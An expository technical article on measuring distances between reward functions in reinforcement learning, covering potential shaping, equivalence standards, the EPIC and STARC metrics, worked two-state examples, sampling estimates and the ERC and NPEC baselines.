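# Measuring how far apart two reward functions are: the EPIC and STARC metrics

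## Why reward functions are hard to compare

A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes in an environment. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The reward represents the goal, and training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour collects the most reward over time. The reward function for a game is easy to write because the score already exists. For most other tasks nobody can write it down in full, so researchers infer one from human judgements or behaviour. They then need to know how close the inferred reward function is to the intended one.

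*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), and *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison. Both methods compute a number for how far apart two reward functions are, without training an agent on either. They first remove differences that don't affect which behaviour is better, then measure what remains. Much of the theory is about how to decide which differences to remove.

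### Decision processes, policies and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition function τ, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s') and a discount γ between 0 and 1. The transition function gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

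A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy traces out a trajectory ξ, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of the trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

G(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The expected return J(π) is the average of G over the trajectories that π produces. J ranks all policies, with the optimal ones at the top, and this ranking is called the ordering of policies.

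An environment with two states, 0 and 1, is small enough to work out by hand. From either state, action a0 moves the agent to state 0 and action a1 moves it to state 1. The discount is 0.5, and the agent starts in state 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward R_A gives 1 for arriving in state 1 and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes a1 receives 1 at every step, so its return is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. An agent that always takes a0 has a return of 0. An agent that never changes state has a return of 2 if it starts in state 1 and 0 if it starts in state 0, which averages to 1. Switching state at every step also gives an average return of 1 (4/3 from state 0 and 2/3 from state 1).

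Regret is the return under the true reward that an agent loses by following a policy that some other reward ranks higher. Suppose R_A is the true reward, but the agent trains on a mistaken one that gives reward for arriving in state 0. The agent will learn to always take a0. Its regret is 2 − 0 = 2, the largest possible here.

### Where learned rewards come from

Reward learning draws mostly on two kinds of data. In the first, a person looks at two trajectories and picks the better one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the common statistical model of such choices. The probability that the person picks ξ₂ over ξ₁ is

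exp(βG(ξ₂)) / (exp(βG(ξ₁)) + exp(βG(ξ₂))),

where β sets how reliable the person is. Mistakes are likely when the two returns are close and rare when they are far apart. The learning algorithm looks for a reward function that makes the recorded choices probable.

The second kind of data is demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour, so it must assume how that behaviour depends on the reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists the three usual assumptions, which are that the expert acts optimally, that the expert chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value (Boltzmann rationality), or that the expert maximises return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably (maximal causal entropy).

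Neither kind of data identifies a single reward function, even in unlimited quantity. If two reward functions produce exactly the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them, and a faultless algorithm could return either. A useful comparison should not penalise the algorithm for which one it returns, as long as the choice does not affect the behaviour people want from the agent.

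### Why the obvious tests fail

The most direct way to compare two reward functions is to treat each as a list of numbers, one per transition, and take the L2 distance between the lists, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences. Skalse and colleagues point out in the STARC paper that this distance can be large when two rewards rank all policies identically and small when they rank them in opposite orders. For example, R and 10R can be arbitrarily far apart, while εR and −εR are almost the same list when ε is very small. In the two-state environment, R_A gives rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1 on the transitions 0→0, 0→1, 1→0 and 1→1. Its L2 distance from 10R_A is about 12.7, while 0.01R_A and −0.01R_A are only 0.028 apart.

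Rescaling both lists to the same length would fix these particular cases but not the general problem, because two reward functions can differ in pattern as well as size and still rank every policy the same way.

A more familiar test in machine learning is to count how often the learned reward agrees with held-out human comparisons. This test is limited because optimisation changes which transitions matter. The data came from one set of behaviours, but an agent trained on the learned reward will move to others, particularly those that the reward overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of how developers train language models on people's choices between answers, describes this as a change of distribution. Good prediction on the training distribution does not guarantee good prediction on the distribution that the optimised policy produces.

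*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports rewards learned from preferences that had similarly high accuracy on training and test comparisons. Policies trained on these rewards nevertheless scored very poorly under the true reward, compared with policies trained on the true reward directly. The learned rewards consistently scored the poor policies higher than the policies trained on the true reward, so weak policy training cannot explain the result. The learned rewards were wrong in ways that the test comparisons did not reveal.

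Studies of language models have had similar results, with a qualification. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that scores reward models by accuracy, found that its scores gave a strong signal for best-of-N sampling, where a model drafts several answers and the reward model selects one. For full reinforcement learning, the paper describes such accuracy as necessary but not sufficient. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models' accuracy with the performance of the language models trained with them. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with that performance, and predicted it much less well than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set. Accuracy can therefore be useful, but how useful depends heavily on where the test examples come from.

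The third approach, the rollout method, is to train a policy on the learned reward, run it, and score its behaviour with the true reward. This deals with the change of distribution, at least within the environment tested. Gleave and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on it. First, training a policy often takes a lot of computation. Second, the method produces false negatives, because a correct reward scores badly if training fails to optimise it. Third, it produces false positives. Suppose an agent can reach three states A, B and C, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. A learned reward that ranks A first but C above B will pass the test, because the agent still goes to A. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the same agent will go to C, the worst of the three.

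A recent robotics result resembles that last case. *CriticHack* (2026) examined rewards computed from camera images for simulated drawer and stacking tasks, and concluded that a policy's success rate after optimisation does not show whether the policy has learned to act on the wrong object. The paper recommends testing how a reward scores coherent failures, such as doing the right thing to the wrong object, and monitoring training with measurements that do not depend on the reward.

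Rollouts are still useful despite these problems, and Gleave and colleagues trained policies to check whether EPIC predicts anything. But a rollout shows only how one policy behaves in one environment, and because rollouts are purely empirical, they cannot provide the quantity that a theorem about reward learning would need.

### Changes that leave the ordering alone

A direct comparison has to begin with the ways in which two reward functions can differ harmlessly. Three matter here.

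Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same constant c > 0. This also multiplies every expected return by c, so the ordering of policies by expected return does not change. But if training maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, multiplying the reward by 10 makes the bonus relatively less important, and the resulting policy can change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that only scaling, of the three transformations, could affect such an objective.

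A less obvious transformation is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every transition from s to s'. Here Φ, called a potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the idea in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) because they wanted to know when engineers can safely add hints to a reward to speed up learning.

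Carelessly chosen bonus rewards can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides recount an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen's simplified version has no discounting and gives a reward of −1 for every move and 100 at the goal. If each forward move also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward followed by a step back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can collect more reward by repeating this loop for ever than by reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, the agent loses the 3 again when it steps back, and the loop earns −2.

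The general argument is a telescoping sum. Along a trajectory, shaping adds the following to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second. The term γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels its counterpart from the third, and so on down the line. After n steps only two terms survive:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

With finitely many states Φ cannot grow without limit, and since γ is below 1 the first term shrinks to zero as n increases. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every infinite trajectory by Φ(s₀), the potential of the state where it began. Averaging over trajectories gives

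J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)],

where J' is the expected return under the shaped reward. The environment draws the starting state before the policy takes its first action, so the subtracted amount is the same for every policy. Shaping moves the whole scale of returns up or down and leaves the gaps between policies exactly as they were.

In the two-state environment, let Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 2, and call the shaped reward R_B.

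| Transition | R_A | Added by shaping | R_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→0 | 0 | 0.5·0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 0→1 | 1 | 0.5·2 − 0 = 1 | 2 |
| 1→0 | 0 | 0.5·0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |
| 1→1 | 1 | 0.5·2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |

Under R_B, the expected return of each policy falls by exactly 1, which is the expected potential of the starting state, (0 + 2)/2. R_B looks like a different task at first because it gives a positive reward for entering state 1, a negative reward for leaving it, and zero reward for remaining there.

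| Policy | J under R_A | J under R_B |
|---|---|---|
| Always a1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stay in the current state | 1 | 0 |
| Switch state at every step | 1 | 0 |
| Always a0 | 0 | −1 |

L2 distance does not capture this. R_B is about 2.45 from R_A, while a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good, is only 1.41 from R_A. Even after R_A and R_B are rescaled to length 1, they are still 1 apart, half the maximum of 2.

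Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping when γ is below 1. If Φ has the same value k in every state, shaping adds γk − k = (γ − 1)k to each transition, which equals c when k = c/(γ − 1). With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to every reward corresponds to a potential of −2 in both states and raises every return by 2. The equivalence no longer holds at γ = 1, because a constant potential adds nothing to the rewards. Adding a constant to each step of an endless trajectory, however, makes the return diverge.

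The last transformation, S'-redistribution, takes its name from the next state S'. Skalse and colleagues defined it in their 2022 paper on invariance. It changes the rewards for different next states in any way that keeps the expected reward of each state-action pair the same under τ:

E[R₂(s, a, S')] = E[R₁(s, a, S')], with S' drawn from τ(s, a)

Suppose action a1 succeeded only half the time and otherwise left the agent in state 0. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure would have a mean of 0.5, the same as a reward of 0.5 for either outcome. Expected return J averages over outcomes, so the two reward functions give every policy the same J.

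S'-redistribution also permits any change to the reward for transitions that cannot occur. In the original two-state environment, a0 never leads to state 1. R_A is still defined for every combination of state, action and next state, and it assigns a reward of 1 to (0, a0, 1). Raising that reward to 100 does not change any policy's return.

### Two notions of equivalence

Whether such a change is really harmless depends on what the learned reward is for. The literature has two different standards.

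The older standard requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies under every possible transition function. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that positive scaling and potential shaping meet this standard, and that any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. EPIC follows this standard and treats two rewards as equivalent when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a shaping term. The two rewards in the false positive with states A, B and C do not meet this standard, because they share an optimal policy only when A is reachable.

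The second standard, which STARC uses, counts two rewards as equivalent if they order all policies the same way in one fixed environment with a known τ and γ. Skalse and Abate proved that this happens exactly when the rewards differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution. The result holds for any starting distribution, as long as the agent can reach every state.

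Requiring two reward functions to order all policies the same way is stricter than requiring them to have the same optimal policies. If we change one entry of R_A so that moving from state 1 to state 0 gives a reward of −10, always taking a1 is still the best policy, with a return of 2. But switching states at every step now returns −9, which is worse than the −5 from always taking a0, whereas under R_A switching was better. The order of the other policies matters because reinforcement learning often stops short of the best one. For that reason, Skalse and colleagues suggested that it may be prudent to preserve the entire order.

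Fixing the environment, however, makes the second standard more lenient, which is risky if the environment later changes. The reward that gives 100 for the impossible triple (0, a0, 1) is equivalent to R_A in the original environment. But if in deployment a0 carries the agent from state 0 to state 1 one time in ten, the expected reward for a0 in state 0 becomes 10, against 1 for a1. An agent trained on this reward will then take the wrong action.

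The 2022 invariance paper proves a general version of this result. S'-redistribution under the training dynamics can turn any reward into one with any chosen expected values under the deployment dynamics, at every state-action pair where the two dynamics differ. If a learning method cannot distinguish rewards that differ by S'-redistribution, its data offer no guarantee in the deployment environment.

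Two reward functions can order policies the same way under all dynamics and still differ by more than scaling and shaping, as a counterexample from Skalse and Abate shows. One function gives a reward of 1 when action a₁ in state s₁ leads back to s₁ and 0.5 when it leads to s₂. The other swaps these two values, and both give zero everywhere else. Under any dynamics, the expected reward for taking a₁ in s₁ is either positive for both functions or zero for both. Their expected rewards therefore differ only by a positive scale factor that depends on the dynamics, so they always order policies the same way.

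This does not contradict the 1999 theorem, which concerns transformations that must be safe for every reward. As Gleave and colleagues state it, adding any term other than potential shaping will, for some reward and some dynamics, replace the optimal policies with entirely different ones. A particular pair of rewards can differ by such a term and still have the same optimal policies because of how they happen to be constructed. The consequence for EPIC is fairly mild. It can assign a positive distance to two rewards that have the same optimal policies in every environment.

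### Why a pseudometric is wanted

A metric is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality (going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly), and is zero only between identical objects. Because of the last condition, no metric works here, since R_A and R_B are different functions that should be at distance zero. A pseudometric satisfies the other conditions but allows different objects to be at distance zero. For any notion of equivalence between rewards, some pseudometric gives zero to every equivalent pair.

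The distance should also be informative when it is not zero. Ideally, a small distance guarantees small regret.

The triangle inequality has a practical use as well. Comparing a learned reward with the true one requires access to the true one, which researchers seldom have outside benchmarks, and even there it may be costly to query. Gleave and colleagues suggest paying that cost once. Query the true reward R enough times to build a proxy R_P within a distance ε of it, and compare each new learned reward R̂ with the proxy. Writing d for the distance, the inequality then gives

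d(R̂, R) ≤ d(R̂, R_P) + ε,

so the error from using the proxy never exceeds ε, however many learned rewards one goes on to test.

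## EPIC: remove shaping, then correlate

EPIC first replaces each reward function with a standard representative, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping. It then measures how strongly the two representatives correlate over a chosen distribution of transitions. Differences in scale do not affect the correlation.

### The canonical reward

Because any potential Φ will do for shaping, every reward belongs to an infinite family of equivalents. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, point out that working with whole families is unwieldy. It is easier to pick one member of each family by a fixed rule and apply an ordinary distance to the members picked. This step is canonicalisation, and the rule that Gleave and colleagues chose is

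C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') − E[R(s, A, S')] + γ · E[R(s', A, S')] − γ · E[R(S, A, S')]

The lower-case letters stand for the transition whose canonical reward we want, and the capitals are random variables. S and S' come independently from a distribution over states, D_S, and A comes from a distribution over actions, D_A. Whoever computes the distance chooses both distributions. The formula does not use the starting states or the transition function τ, even to sample S'.

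A shorthand makes the formula easier to read. Let m(s) = E[R(s, A, S')] be the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are random. Then

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γE[m(S)]

The term −m(s) subtracts the average reward for leaving s, which cancels any bonus that R gives for every transition out of s. The term γm(s') adds the discounted average reward for leaving the next state. Together, these two terms are potential shaping with m as the potential. The last term shifts every reward by the same constant, which is also a form of shaping when γ is below 1. C(R) therefore differs from R only by shaping and ranks policies in the same order.

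In their conference slides, Gleave and colleagues describe the canonical reward by its main property, that the mean reward for leaving any state is zero. We can check this by averaging C(R)(s, A, S') over A and S'. The first term gives m(s), which −m(s) cancels, and the remaining terms γE[m(S')] and −γE[m(S)] cancel because S and S' have the same distribution.

For γ below 1, no other member of the family has this property. Shaping the canonical reward by Φ changes the mean reward for leaving s by γE[Φ(S)] − Φ(s). For this change to be zero in every state, Φ must have the same value k everywhere, with k = γk. Since γ is below 1, k must be zero, so the shaping changes nothing.

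### Why the potential cancels

Let R' be R shaped by some potential Φ, and write φ for the average potential E[Φ(S)]. The average reward for leaving s becomes

m'(s) = m(s) + γφ − Φ(s)

because the next state is random and contributes γφ on average, while the current state is fixed and contributes −Φ(s). The table puts this into the four terms of the canonical reward and separates what comes from R from what comes from Φ.

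| Term of C(R') | Part from R | Part from Φ |
|---|---|---|
| R'(s, a, s') | R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γm'(s') | γm(s') | γ²φ − γΦ(s') |
| −m'(s) | −m(s) | −γφ + Φ(s) |
| −γE[m'(S)] | −γE[m(S)] | −γ²φ + γφ |

The middle column adds up to C(R). In the right-hand column, γΦ(s') in the top row cancels −γΦ(s') in the row below it, −Φ(s) cancels Φ(s), and the four terms in φ cancel in pairs. So C(R') = C(R) for every potential and every choice of D_S and D_A.

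The proof relies on S and S' having the same distribution. If their distributions differed, the terms in φ would leave the same remainder for every transition, and the correlation step would remove it.

Other rules can pick a representative equally well. Jenner and colleagues treat shaping as a discounted version of the gradient in vector calculus and choose the member of each family with zero divergence. For this member, the weighted total reward on transitions out of any state equals γ times the weighted total reward on transitions into it. Each family has exactly one such member, which also has the smallest L2 norm in the family.

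The choice of rule does not affect which rewards are at distance zero, but it does affect the other distances. For example, one reward in the two-state environment is 1 for moving from state 0 to state 1 and 0 otherwise. The Pearson distance between its representative and that of R_A is 0.53 under EPIC's rule with uniform distributions, and 0.54 under the zero-divergence rule with equal weights.

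### Pearson distance

The Pearson correlation ρ measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, from 1 for a perfect rising line to −1 for a perfect falling one. To compute it, we standardise each quantity by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Writing Z(X) and Z(Y) for the results, ρ is the average of Z(X)·Z(Y). The Pearson distance is

D_ρ(X, Y) = √((1 − ρ)/2)

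If we replace X with aX + c, where a is positive, subtracting the mean removes c and dividing by the standard deviation removes a, so Z(X) and the distance stay the same. If a is negative, Z(X) changes sign and ρ becomes −ρ.

The square root makes the Pearson distance satisfy the triangle inequality. The average of (Z(X) − Z(Y))² is 1 + 1 − 2ρ, which equals 4D_ρ², so the Pearson distance is half the root-mean-square gap between the standardised quantities. Root-mean-square gaps obey the triangle inequality because they behave like straight-line distances.

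To get from this to EPIC, we need a coverage distribution D over transitions. EPIC is the Pearson distance between the canonical rewards of transitions drawn from D:

D_EPIC(R₁, R₂) = D_ρ(C(R₁)(S, A, S'), C(R₂)(S, A, S')), with (S, A, S') drawn jointly from D

Gleave and colleagues prove three facts about this distance, which follow quickly from the two steps. It is a pseudometric because the Pearson distance is one. It lies between 0 and 1 because ρ lies between −1 and 1. Replacing either reward with an equivalent one does not change it. If R' equals λR plus a shaping term, with λ positive, canonicalisation removes the shaping and leaves C(λR). This equals λC(R), since C(R) is built from R by adding and averaging, and scaling by a positive λ does not change the correlation.

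The EPIC distance is undefined for rewards that are zero everywhere or are shaped versions of zero. Their canonical form is zero on every transition, so its standard deviation is zero and the correlation doesn't exist. Including these rewards requires assigning their distances by convention.

Skalse and colleagues rewrite EPIC in a form that is easier to compare with STARC. They assume that D also draws the state, action and next state independently, from D_S and D_A. The canonical rewards then have mean zero, so standardising them only means dividing each by its weighted L2 norm. EPIC is half the L2 distance between the two normalised rewards.

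### The two-state example

In the two-state environment, R_A gives 1 for arriving in state 1, and R_B is R_A shaped by Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 2. D_S and D_A are uniform, and D puts equal weight on the four possible transitions. For comparison, a third reward, R_switch, gives 1 for changing state and 0 for staying.

Under R_A the average reward for leaving either state is 0.5, so m is the same everywhere and canonicalisation only subtracts 0.5 from each reward. Under R_B the averages are m(0) = (0 + 2)/2 = 1 and m(1) = (−2 + 0)/2 = −1, and the overall mean is 0. For the transition 0→1 this gives

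C(R_B) = 2 + 0.5·(−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5

The other three transitions work out the same way.

| Transition | R_A | R_B | R_switch | C(R_A) | C(R_B) | C(R_switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0→1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1→0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1→1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

R_A and R_B describe the same task, but without canonicalisation they have a correlation of 0.71 and a Pearson distance of about 0.38. Their canonical forms are identical, so their EPIC distance is 0.

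R_switch has a correlation of 0 with R_A, so its distance from R_A is √0.5, about 0.71. An agent that maximises R_switch changes state at every step and earns a return of 1 under R_A, halfway between the best possible (2) and the worst (0). The reward −R_A is at distance 1, and an agent that maximises it always takes a0 and earns 0 under R_A. Distance and regret rise together here, but an example this small is little evidence about other environments.

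The same rewards show that the Pearson distance needs its square root to satisfy the triangle inequality. The sum of R_A and R_switch has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them. If we used 1 − ρ as the distance, R_A and R_switch would be 1 apart, but their distances to the sum would add up to only 0.59. With the square root, R_A and R_switch are 0.71 apart, and their distances to the sum add up to 0.77.

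Canonicalisation only shifted R_A by a constant because R_A depends only on the next state. For any such reward, m has the same value in every state, so the correction is constant. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this fact. Its reward comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and the true reward is high when the agent reaches a goal state and low otherwise. Both depend only on the state reached, so EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance between them and the averaging step is unnecessary.

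### Cliffs and slippery floors

Gleave and colleagues illustrated EPIC on a three-by-three grid in which the agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay still. They wrote several reward functions by hand and computed the distances between them exactly, with a discount of 0.99. The state and action distributions were uniform, and the coverage distribution gave equal weight to every action in every cell.

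The EPIC distance between two of the rewards, Sparse and Dense, is 0 because Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse. They assign different numbers to the moves and look unrelated when drawn on the grid.

Path and Cliff have the same optimal policies as long as every move succeeds, yet their EPIC distance is 0.27. For comparison, the distance between Sparse and Cliff is 0.37. Path and Cliff differ when a move can fail, because Cliff gives a reward of −4 for falling off the edge. An agent that always moves where it intends can walk along the middle row, right beside the drop, without incurring that penalty. On a slippery floor it sometimes falls, so the best policy under Cliff takes the top row instead, accepting a penalty of −1 to stay away from the edge. Roughly, if the agent incurs each penalty at most once and nothing else differs, the detour is worthwhile when the chance of falling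 exceeds one in four.

A rollout on the dry grid would not reveal this difference, because an agent trained on either reward takes the same route. EPIC detects it because the coverage distribution includes the moves into the cliff, which a well-trained agent avoids. With the same coverage distribution, the distance would be 0.27 whether or not the floor was slippery. It therefore overstates the practical difference between the two rewards for someone certain that the floor will always be dry, but it is a sensible warning for anyone who thinks the floor might be slippery.

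The square root stretches the lower end of the distance scale. A correlation of 0.98 still gives a distance of 0.1, and a distance of 0.01 requires a correlation of 0.9998. Distances of 0.27 and 0.37 correspond to correlations of about 0.85 and 0.73. Two uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and only exact opposites have a distance of 1.

### What each distribution does

EPIC requires the user to choose three distributions. D_S and D_A determine the averages that canonicalisation subtracts, while D determines which transitions count in the correlation.

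Any choice of D_S and D_A removes shaping completely. The choice still matters when a reward contains errors, because an error on one transition enters the averages and spreads to the canonical rewards of others. Gleave and colleagues calculate how far. If the reward for a single transition from x to x' by action u changes by an amount λ > 0, the correction that canonicalisation adds changes by at most

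λ · (1 + γD_S(x)) · D_A(u) · D_S(x')

where D_S(x) is the probability of x under D_S, and likewise for the others. In the two-state environment with uniform distributions this is 0.31λ. With 100 states and 10 actions, also uniform, it is only about 0.001λ. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend distributions that spread their weight widely, so that no single transition has much influence.

Changing the coverage distribution D has a more direct effect on the distance, even when the reward functions stay the same. If D contains only transitions that start in state 0 of the two-state environment, changing state is the same event as arriving in state 1, and the EPIC distance between R_A and R_switch falls from 0.71 to 0. If D contains only transitions that start in state 1, changing state means arriving in state 0, and the distance rises to 1.

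According to the slides by Gleave and colleagues, narrow coverage overestimates similarity and broad coverage underestimates it. A narrow distribution usually makes two rewards look more similar by leaving out the places where they disagree, but it can also make them look less similar, as the distance of 1 in the last example shows. A very broad distribution gives weight to transitions that no agent will make, where a learned reward may be wrong without consequence. The paper recommends covering the transitions that could plausibly happen. If both D_S and D leave out a state, the rewards for that state don't affect the distance.

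Even when D excludes impossible transitions, canonicalisation can still include them, because it draws the next state independently of the current state and action. The harmless change to R_A from section one, a reward of 100 for the impossible transition (0, a0, 1), raises the average reward for leaving state 0 and increases the EPIC distance from 0 to 0.84. Gleave and colleagues accept the use of impossible transitions because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate.

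### Estimating the distance from samples

In an environment with few states, a computer can work out every average exactly. For larger or continuous environments Gleave and colleagues use samples:

1. Draw a batch of N_V transitions (s, a, s') from the coverage distribution D.
2. Draw a second batch of N_M pairs, each a state x from D_S and an action u from D_A.
3. For each transition in the first batch, compute R(s, a, s'), add γ times the average of R(s', u, x) over the second batch, and subtract the average of R(s, u, x) over the second batch.
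4. Do the same for the other reward function, and compute the Pearson distance between the two lists of N_V numbers.

Both averages use the sampled state x as the random next state. The procedure leaves out the constant γE[m(S)] because it doesn't affect the correlation and estimating it would take on the order of N_M² more evaluations.

Using the same second batch for all the transitions prevents a small sample from making two equivalent rewards look different, apart from rounding error. Shaping adds −Φ(s') to every term in the average for s' and −Φ(s) to every term in the average for s. These terms exactly cancel the potential in R'(s, a, s'), whatever the batch contains, and leave only a constant that depends on the average potential of the sampled states. Sampling error therefore affects only the distances between rewards that are not equivalent.

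The computation passes through the whole second batch for each transition in the first, so the running time is proportional to N_V × N_M. Gleave and colleagues set both to 32,768 in their main experiments, for a total of about 1.07 billion reward evaluations. A quick version with both set to 4,096 needs about 17 million.

The EPIC paper reports timings for a quick and a full version of the method on 25 comparisons among five reward functions, for a simple task where an agent accelerates left or right along a line. The quick version, repeated three times with fresh samples, took 17 seconds, and its 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide. The full version, with 30 repeats, took 1 hour 52 minutes and narrowed the intervals to at most 0.006. Training three policies on each of the five rewards would have taken just over four hours, by the paper's estimate.

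EPIC saves time by using far less experience of the environment. The full version drew 65,536 samples, while training a single policy took a million steps. EPIC evaluates the reward function very many times, but each evaluation of a learned reward takes little compute because the learned rewards in these experiments are small neural networks. The samples still have to cover the relevant transitions well, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) argues that direct comparison methods are poorly suited to cases where data collection reaches only a small share of them.

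### A proxy for a costly true reward

Evaluating the true reward R a billion times is impractical if each evaluation means asking a person or running a compute-heavy simulation. Instead, a proxy R_P can be fitted once to within a distance ε of R and reused to evaluate every learned reward R̂. Gleave and colleagues have benchmarks in mind, which may take a lot of work to build but must be quick to run.

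The true distance exceeds the one measured from the proxy by at most ε, as shown earlier. The triangle inequality also gives a lower limit, if we go from R̂ to R_P by way of R:

D_EPIC(R̂, R) ≥ D_EPIC(R̂, R_P) − ε

A benchmark must also rank learned rewards against each other, and the errors in their distances can add up. Suppose ε is 0.05 and two learned rewards are 0.20 and 0.28 from the proxy. Their distances from the true reward could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 and from 0.23 to 0.33. These ranges overlap, so we cannot tell from the inequality alone which one is closer. We can only when the measured distances differ by more than 2ε, which is 0.10 here.

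An ε of 0.05 is also hard to reach, because it requires a correlation of 0.995 between the canonical forms of the proxy and the true reward. A correlation of 0.9 gives an ε of 0.22. Checking ε means comparing the proxy with R itself, and the sampling procedure above requires many evaluations of R to do this, including some on transitions that may never occur. The builder of the benchmark has to do this only once, but the result holds only for the distributions used in the check. Someone who later changes the coverage distribution needs a new value of ε.

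## EPIC tested on learned rewards in simulated control tasks

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on simulated tasks whose true reward they knew, to see whether equivalent rewards have a distance of zero and whether a learned reward's distance from the true one predicts how well policies trained on the learned reward perform. They knew of no earlier method for comparing reward functions directly, so they devised two simpler distances as baselines.

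### The two baselines

Episode return correlation (ERC) compares total returns instead of individual rewards. Earlier researchers had plotted the return of each episode under one reward against its return under another, and ERC is the Pearson distance of such a plot:

D_ERC(R₁, R₂) = D_ρ(G₁(ξ), G₂(ξ)), with ξ drawn from a distribution over trajectories

G₁ and G₂ are the returns under the two rewards. Positive scaling doesn't affect their correlation, but shaping can, because it lowers the return of an endless trajectory by the potential of its starting state. If every episode starts in the same state, all returns fall by the same amount and the correlation doesn't change. It can change when the starting state varies, because the returns then fall by different amounts.

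The two-state environment has random starts, so ERC gives the wrong distance there. When an agent picks actions at random, its returns under R_A are spread evenly between 0 and 2, with a variance of 1/3. Its returns under R_B are the same, less 2 whenever the episode starts in state 1, which adds 1 to the variance. The correlation and the ERC distance are therefore both 0.5, although the two rewards are equivalent. Larger potentials cause larger errors. Adding the same huge potential to two unrelated rewards drives their ERC distance towards 0, because the starting state then almost entirely determines both returns, and adding opposite potentials drives it towards 1.

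The other baseline, nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC), searches for the closest match. It takes every reward R₁' that is equivalent to R₁ and finds the smallest L^p distance to R₂:

D_U(R₁, R₂) = inf L^p(R₁', R₂), over all R₁' equivalent to R₁

L^p is the average of |R₁' − R₂|^p over the coverage distribution, raised to the power 1/p. Searching over equivalents of both rewards would be useless, since scaling can bring any two rewards arbitrarily close to zero and so to each other. Searching on one side only makes the result depend on the size of R₂, so NPEC divides by the distance from the zero reward:

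D_NPEC(R₁, R₂) = D_U(R₁, R₂) / D_U(0, R₂)

When computed exactly, NPEC lies between 0 and 1 and, like EPIC, is unaffected by scaling and shaping. It isn't always symmetric, so it isn't a pseudometric. The bigger difficulty is that, outside small environments, the search requires training a neural network to represent the potential, along with a scale and a constant. If training stops short of the best match, the numerator and denominator are both too large, so the ratio can be too high or too low.

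### Hand-written rewards

In PointMass, the agent accelerates left or right on a line and tries to reach the centre. The sparse reward gives 1 within 0.05 of the centre, and the dense reward is a shaped version of it. Gleave and colleagues wrote each with and without a penalty for acceleration, which makes two equivalent sparse-dense pairs. A fifth reward is minus the distance from the centre.

EPIC gave less than 0.001 for both equivalent pairs. For one of them, NPEC gave 0.58 in one direction and 0.22 in the other. The true distance is 0 in both directions, so these figures are entirely search error. NPEC was more accurate on the other pair, giving 0.04.

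ERC gave distances of 0.56 and 0.55 for the equivalent pairs because the agent's starting position varies. It gave a distance of only 0.11 for two rewards that differ in the acceleration penalty, compared with 0.51 for EPIC. More samples would not fix these errors, because the 95% confidence intervals for ERC were already at most 0.016 wide.

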